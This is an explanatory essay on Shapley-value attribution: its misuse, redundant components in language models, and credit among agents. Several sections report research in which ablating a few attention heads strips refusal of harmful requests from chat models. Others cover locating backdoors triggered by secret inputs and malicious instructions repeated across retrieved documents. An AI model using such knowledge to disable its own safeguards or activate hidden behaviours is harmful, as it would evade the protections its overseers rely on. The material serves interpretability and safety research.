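Other users read attributions as facts about customers or sales rather than about the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model, such as which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied. The review establishes that these methods don't support such conclusions, but not that the conclusions are false.

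Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features. They compared the signs, rankings and top features of the attributions with those of the true effects. SHAP and LIME often gave the wrong sign, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. The errors became more frequent as the number of features grew.

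A SHAP credit depends partly on how far a feature's value is from the average, so its sign alone doesn't show whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the outcome. Suppose each extra year of warranty raises sales by 2 units and the average warranty is 3 years. A product with a 2-year warranty correctly gets a credit of −2, because it sells less than it would with an average warranty. A careless reader would conclude that warranties reduce sales. Dividing the credit by the distance from the average, −1 year, gives the true effect of 2 units per year.

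Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers may use attributions to propose hypotheses but need other methods to test them. They found that averaging over several accurate models also helped. Neither practice removes the problem completely, because the model may still rely on a correlated substitute.

Switching to another explanation method does not solve the problem either. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and several other methods all assign importance to suppressors, such as the carbohydrates in the diabetes example.

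### Tasks in which explanations helped

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on what the person already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they had to detect deceptive texts, but explanations made little difference when they had to decide whether a text was positive or negative. The paper attributes the second result to the explanations containing little information about the right answer that people's own judgments had missed. Both results are about explanations in general, so they don't establish that Shapley values would help with either task.

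In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a version of SHAP around this idea. They start with the value of information, which is how much better an ideal decision-maker could do by using that information. In their example, getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella needlessly is a loss of 50. If the chance of rain is 30%, the best choice without a forecast is to leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 30. A perfect forecast would prevent that loss, so it is worth 30, but it is worth nothing to someone whose decisions already anticipate the rain perfectly.

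Guo and colleagues' method, ILIV-SHAP, explains how much an AI's prediction adds to a person's own judgment, rather than the prediction itself. It credits features for making the prediction useful to that person. In an online experiment, they asked people to make decisions with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions improved decisions more for people who saw ILIV-SHAP alongside ordinary SHAP values than for those who saw only ordinary SHAP values or no explanation. Both explanations used the same Shapley formula, so the extra benefit came from a game that fitted the user's task more closely.

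## Components of a language model that back each other up

Shapley values can also divide credit among the parts of a model instead of its inputs. In a language model, these are often individual neurons or attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The worth of a coalition is how strongly the model shows some behaviour when only that coalition's parts are working. Developers want to find the parts that produce a harmful behaviour so they can remove them, and the parts that produce a protective one, such as refusing dangerous requests, so they can preserve them. The same calculation works for segments of a prompt and for AI agents in a team. In all these settings, some players may be able to substitute for others.

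### Ten interchangeable parts

Suppose a model has ten components, any one of which can produce a harmful behaviour on its own. This is the copied-key game with ten copies. Whichever component joins first adds 1 and the others add nothing, so each gets a credit of 0.1. An auditor who flags every component with a credit above 0.2 flags none. The behaviour continues after any nine components are removed and stops only when all ten are gone.

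The credits are correct for this game, so the problem is the threshold. The auditor could notice it by adding up the credits, because the total is 1 and the flagged components account for none of it. But the auditor couldn't tell from the total whether the components are backups, because ten components that were all needed would also get 0.1 each.

Backups can get even less credit if the behaviour also depends on a part that has no backup. Add an eleventh component that must be present along with at least one of the ten. A backup now contributes only if the essential component comes first in the order and that backup comes second, so its credit is

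$$\frac{1}{11} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{110} \approx 0.009$$

The essential component gets a Shapley value of 10/11, or about 0.91, which is a hundred times the value of any backup. But the model may need that component for everything it does, which would make it useless as a target for repair.

### Backups in trained networks

Language models contain components that take over when others are disabled. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and co-authors studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads, which they called backup heads, took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behaviour during factual recall, where removing one whole attention layer increases the effect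 of another. The paper calls this surprising because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so the ability to compensate seems like a waste of parameters.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how complete the compensation is. For each head in the model Pythia-1B, it compares what the head directly adds to the score of a possible next word with how much that score changes when the head's normal output is replaced. If a head adds 2 points but the score falls by only 0.5 without it, later parts of the model have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed this self-repair across a million words and word fragments, but the repair was imperfect, so removing these heads still had a small effect.

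Bouchaffra's (2026) attempt to measure redundancy with dividends is much less convincing. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* studied GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama on 500 maths problems. It defined the worth of a group of heads as their joint entropy, which measures how much their attention patterns vary across the problems. In BERT's first layer, almost every pair of heads shared 6.215 units of information, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy.

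But 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500. If every problem produces a different attention pattern in each head, any two heads get exactly this value, even if they do unrelated things, because either pattern identifies the problem. This is the likely explanation, since the method records a head's whole sequence of attention targets, which rarely repeats. The same artefact would produce the negative dividends for groups of three, which Bouchaffra also reads as redundancy.

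Another problem is that the paper's importance score adds a head's overlap with other heads to that head's credit, whereas the paper's general formula for dividends would subtract it. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2 did less damage than removing random heads, so the score is somewhat useful for making models smaller, but it doesn't show how redundant the heads are.

### Neuron Shapley

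Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, in *Neuron Shapley*. A filter is a unit that responds to a visual pattern such as stripes. They disabled a filter by fixing its output at its average, and measured a coalition's worth by the network's accuracy with all other filters disabled and no retraining. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

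They also used the method to repair a network that classified faces by gender and was right for only 54.7% of black women in a test set. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9%, and raised average accuracy across four groups of women and men from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing 105 filters chosen by a competing score based on gradients raised the average only to 88.7%. The repair worked because the remaining filters could not fully take over the role of the harmful ones.

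In an appendix, Ghorbani and Zou report training a second version of this network with dropout, which switches off random filters during training so that the others learn to work without them. The Shapley values moved closer to zero, as would be expected if the filters back each other up. Removing the highest-valued filters also harmed this network less, although removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

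Removing almost half of the filters in the dropout network, starting with those with the lowest Shapley values, reduced accuracy only slightly, so the removed filters did not include an important group of backups. But the test measured overall accuracy, which a rare harmful behaviour would barely affect.

A shortcut in the algorithm could further reduce the estimated credit of filters that have backups. Once so many filters are missing that the network barely works, the algorithm counts any further contributions as zero. But a filter with many backups contributes only when all of them are absent, which in a random order happens mostly when few filters remain.

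### Attention heads and refusal

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that make a model refuse harmful requests. They scored heads by how much the model's response changed without them, not by Shapley values. They removed each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat on its own, and also removed groups of up to five. The model normally complied with 4% of harmful requests, but it complied with 64% after they removed the highest-scoring head for each request.

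They also looked for heads that mattered across a set of requests. On one set, removing the top head raised compliance by 63 percentage points, removing three heads raised it by 72, and removing five raised it by 66. The effect shrank for larger groups because the model sometimes produced nonsense, which didn't count as compliance.

These results came from making a head attend equally to all earlier words. Zhou and colleagues also tried shrinking a head's output to almost nothing. On another set of requests, with heads chosen separately for each request, removing one head this way raised compliance by only 3 points, but removing four raised it by 45. Testing heads one at a time would have missed most of this effect. The two methods' lists of the ten most important heads barely overlapped. Zhou and colleagues think redundancy may be why some safety heads look unimportant, since a head's influence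 can persist after its removal.

The search for groups starts with the highest-scoring head and adds one head at a time. If ten heads were perfect backups for one another, a search that measured only changes in the model's answers would detect no effect in the first nine steps. This search might do better because it measures changes in the model's internal activity, which can shift even when the answer stays the same.

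In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed much larger groups of attention heads from four models. They ranked heads by how strongly their output aligned with the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. In their example, Llama-3 refused a harmful request but answered it after they removed 50 of its 1,024 heads. When they removed 200 heads from another model, Qwen, 46% of its answers were confused or evasive. Removing a large group can therefore damage a model in general, which makes it hard to tell what the group did.

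Huang and colleagues then trained models with random heads switched off, to spread the safety behaviour over more heads. The resulting models were considerably better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This training creates something like the ten interchangeable parts. Backups make a protective behaviour more robust, but they lower the credit of each head. A developer who removed heads with low credit to make the model smaller could therefore remove the whole safeguard.

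Other studies also remove heads in groups. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, and removing 3% of them cut harmful outputs to below 10%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares removing selected heads with removing random ones, because any large removal may change a model's behaviour. The selected heads mostly had the larger effect on the internal signal they were chosen for, but the pattern differed in a Gemma model, which suggests that its refusals depend on more widely distributed parts.

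*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) removes up to 5% of heads or 3% of neurons in order of their safety scores. Both removals greatly reduce the contribution of the heads that trigger refusal, and removing neurons reduces it more. The paper calls this "definitive causal proof" that the removed parts drive refusal. The test shows that the refusal heads depend on those parts, but it measures only the contribution of heads already identified, so it can't rule out that other heads would take over.

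### Searching for the whole group

A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 3 × 10²³ groups of ten, so nobody can test every group. A search through these groups needs a goal, and different goals give different answers for the ten interchangeable parts.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove each part on its own | No effect |
| Calculate Shapley values | 0.1 for each part |
| Find the smallest set that preserves the behaviour | Any one of the ten |
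| Find the smallest set whose removal ends the behaviour | All ten |
| Remove all ten, then restore one | The behaviour returns |

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for identifying isolated heads or neurons. SafeSeek gives every part of the model a switch and learns which to leave on. Its basic goal is to reproduce the model's behaviour with as few parts as possible, which corresponds to the third row of the table. If ten parts back each other up perfectly, it could find one and miss the other nine.

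SafeSeek adds a second goal for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates. The rest of the network must no longer show the behaviour. This goal corresponds to the fourth row and would force the method to find all ten parts. Yu and colleagues tested SafeSeek on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B.

| Behaviour | Parts removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability kept |
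|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.42% | 100% | 0.4% | Over 99% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 0.8% | 96.9% | 92.1% |

The near-total change in both rows is good evidence that no complete backup remained outside the removed group, at least for the requests tested, but it doesn't show that every removed part was necessary. Restoring parts one at a time would help to establish whether each was necessary, and would show which parts can produce the behaviour without the rest of the group.

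For ordinary abilities too, scoring components in groups can work better than scoring them one at a time. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) treats neurons as players that prefer certain partners and looks for stable coalitions. Removing these coalitions reduced performance on unfamiliar data three to five times as much as removing groups chosen by simpler methods. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether a model's recovery from corrupted input depends on particular heads. The test disables 4, 6 or all 8 heads in a layer, one layer at a time.

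### Interactions among hundreds of inputs

Segments of a prompt can back each other up too. If three retrieved documents contain the same malicious instruction, deleting one may not change what an AI agent does. The interaction indices from earlier could reveal this redundancy, but long prompts have too many groups of inputs to list. SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX avoid listing them all by assuming that only a few groups matter.

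Both methods hide random subsets of the input and record how the model's output changes. *SPEX* (2025) describes the output with a Fourier transform, which writes the worth of each coalition as a sum of positive and negative terms:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|T \cap S|}\, F(T)$$

Each Fourier coefficient $F(T)$ measures the importance of a group of inputs $T$. If nearly all the coefficients are zero, an algorithm can find the nonzero ones from a limited number of model runs, and simple formulas then convert them into Shapley values and other indices. SPEX uses Fourier coefficients instead of dividends because Fourier coefficients keep small measurement errors small. The dividend of a group of ten combines 1,024 worths, so their errors can add up.

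SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs. For 100 inputs and interactions among up to five of them, it needs around 20,000 model runs, which is still a lot of computation for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs only about a tenth as many runs. It relies on the observation that when a large group of inputs matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups one step smaller than an important group were also important. Boosted decision trees are good at learning this kind of pattern, so ProxySPEX fits them to the recorded outputs and extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

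Butler and colleagues tested accuracy by hiding new random subsets of the inputs and comparing the predicted outputs with the real ones. On film reviews, question answering and image captions, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, which gives each input a single score. In earlier tests, SHAP did worse than LASSO, and its predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average. That comparison puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because random subsets usually hide about half of the inputs, and SHAP's regression gives the least weight to coalitions of that size.

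ProxySPEX was also applied to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each group of heads was scored by the model's accuracy on US history questions with the other heads in three chosen layers switched off. For the same number of heads kept, the groups selected by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those selected by LASSO or the best of 5,000 random groups. Interactions between heads in the same layer were more important in the deeper layers, so single-head scores are likely to be least reliable there.

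The assumption that few groups matter works better for small sets of backups than for large ones. Hiding a random subset of parts removes both of two duplicates a quarter of the time, but removes all ten interchangeable parts only once in 1,024 times. In 5,000 runs, the behaviour would disappear about five times and look constant otherwise. Its Fourier coefficients are also far from sparse, since all 1,023 non-empty groups have the same tiny coefficient of −1/1,024. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that ProxySPEX does worse when interactions lack the nested pattern it relies on, and that people find interactions harder to read than single scores.

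### Credit among models

Organisations that run many models may want to know which ones they can retire. Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, points out that Shapley values can mislead them, because two identical models each get 1/2 even though they could retire either one.

The paper's alternative asks whether other models can replace the one in question. It compares the model's output $Y_t$ with the best weighted average of its peers' outputs:

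$$R_t(x) = Y_t(x) - \sum_{j \neq t} w_j\, Y_j(x)$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can also serve as the probabilities of sending a query to each peer. If the residual $R_t$ is always zero, the peers can replace the model on average. In a simulation with a strong model, its clone and a specialist, the clone had a high Shapley value but a residual near zero, while the specialist had a low Shapley value but the largest residual.

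The strong model's residual is also zero, because its clone can replace it. Removing both models because their residuals are zero would be a mistake, as it would be for duplicate features with zero leave-one-out scores, so the scores need recalculating after each removal. A large residual doesn't mean a model is useful either, since a model that makes unusual mistakes is also hard to replace.

*Compositional RL* (2026) defines a model's "compositional strength" as its Shapley value in a game among models, which measures its expected usefulness across every team it might join. This suits a developer who doesn't yet know which team will use the model, but if the team is fixed, the model's contribution to that team matters more.

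### Rewards for agents in training

When agents train as a team, splitting credit equally can be useful because it discourages duplicate work. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of language-model agents to find contradictions in a shared collection of documents. A coalition's worth was the quality of its members' combined list of findings. Agents that reported the same finding split the credit for it, and agents that made false claims lost credit.

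The table shows results for teams of four on new documents. Recall is the percentage of real contradictions that the team found, and precision is the percentage of its claims that were correct. F1 combines the two.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 |
| Each agent's own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| The team's score | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
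| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 |

The first two rewards encouraged agents to make many doubtful claims, but the Shapley reward did not. In teams of eight, the Shapley reward again raised precision, from 33.9% to 49.7%, but F1 rose only from 19.5 to 20.1. The reward also included a share of the team's score and passed some credit to agents whose messages others had cited, so these results don't isolate the effect of the Shapley formula.

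Splitting credit weakens the penalty for mistakes that agents share, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all four agents make the same false claim, each receives only about a quarter of the penalty. Independent confirmation of a true finding also earns the team no extra credit, because the combined list counts each finding once.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) deliberately uses the equal split to train a single model. It samples several answers to each problem and divides credit among those that follow the same line of reasoning, so answers that follow a rare one each get more credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a Shapley-based reward for each agent with a shared reward for accuracy and another for using tools well.

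### Blame for failures

Researchers also use Shapley values to trace failures in groups of agents. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns credit to each agent's actions and sums that credit by time, agent and type of behaviour. It estimates the values by sampling because there can be thousands of actions. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) handles a million agents with a continuous version of the Shapley value, equivalent to Integrated Gradients with agents in place of features. At that scale, the average credit is a millionth of the total, so a threshold on individual credit can easily miss a large group of agents that act alike.

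*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines Shapley values with causal inference because correlations alone often fail to separate symptoms from causes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests causes by resampling one step from the same agent, letting the run continue, and measuring how often the outcome changes. For steps that interact, it estimates Shapley values. The evidence for its accuracy so far comes from synthetic cases with known causes.

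Replaying a run with only one step corrected can miss redundant causes, just as removing one head can. Suppose two agents each publish the same password. Correcting either agent's step leaves the password exposed, so neither step seems to matter, while Shapley values split the blame equally between them. If one agent had published the password and a second had failed to block it, Shapley values would split the blame the same way, but correcting either step would have prevented the leak. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes instead of a single root cause. To tell the two password cases apart, an investigator has to replay the run with each step corrected separately and then with both corrected together.
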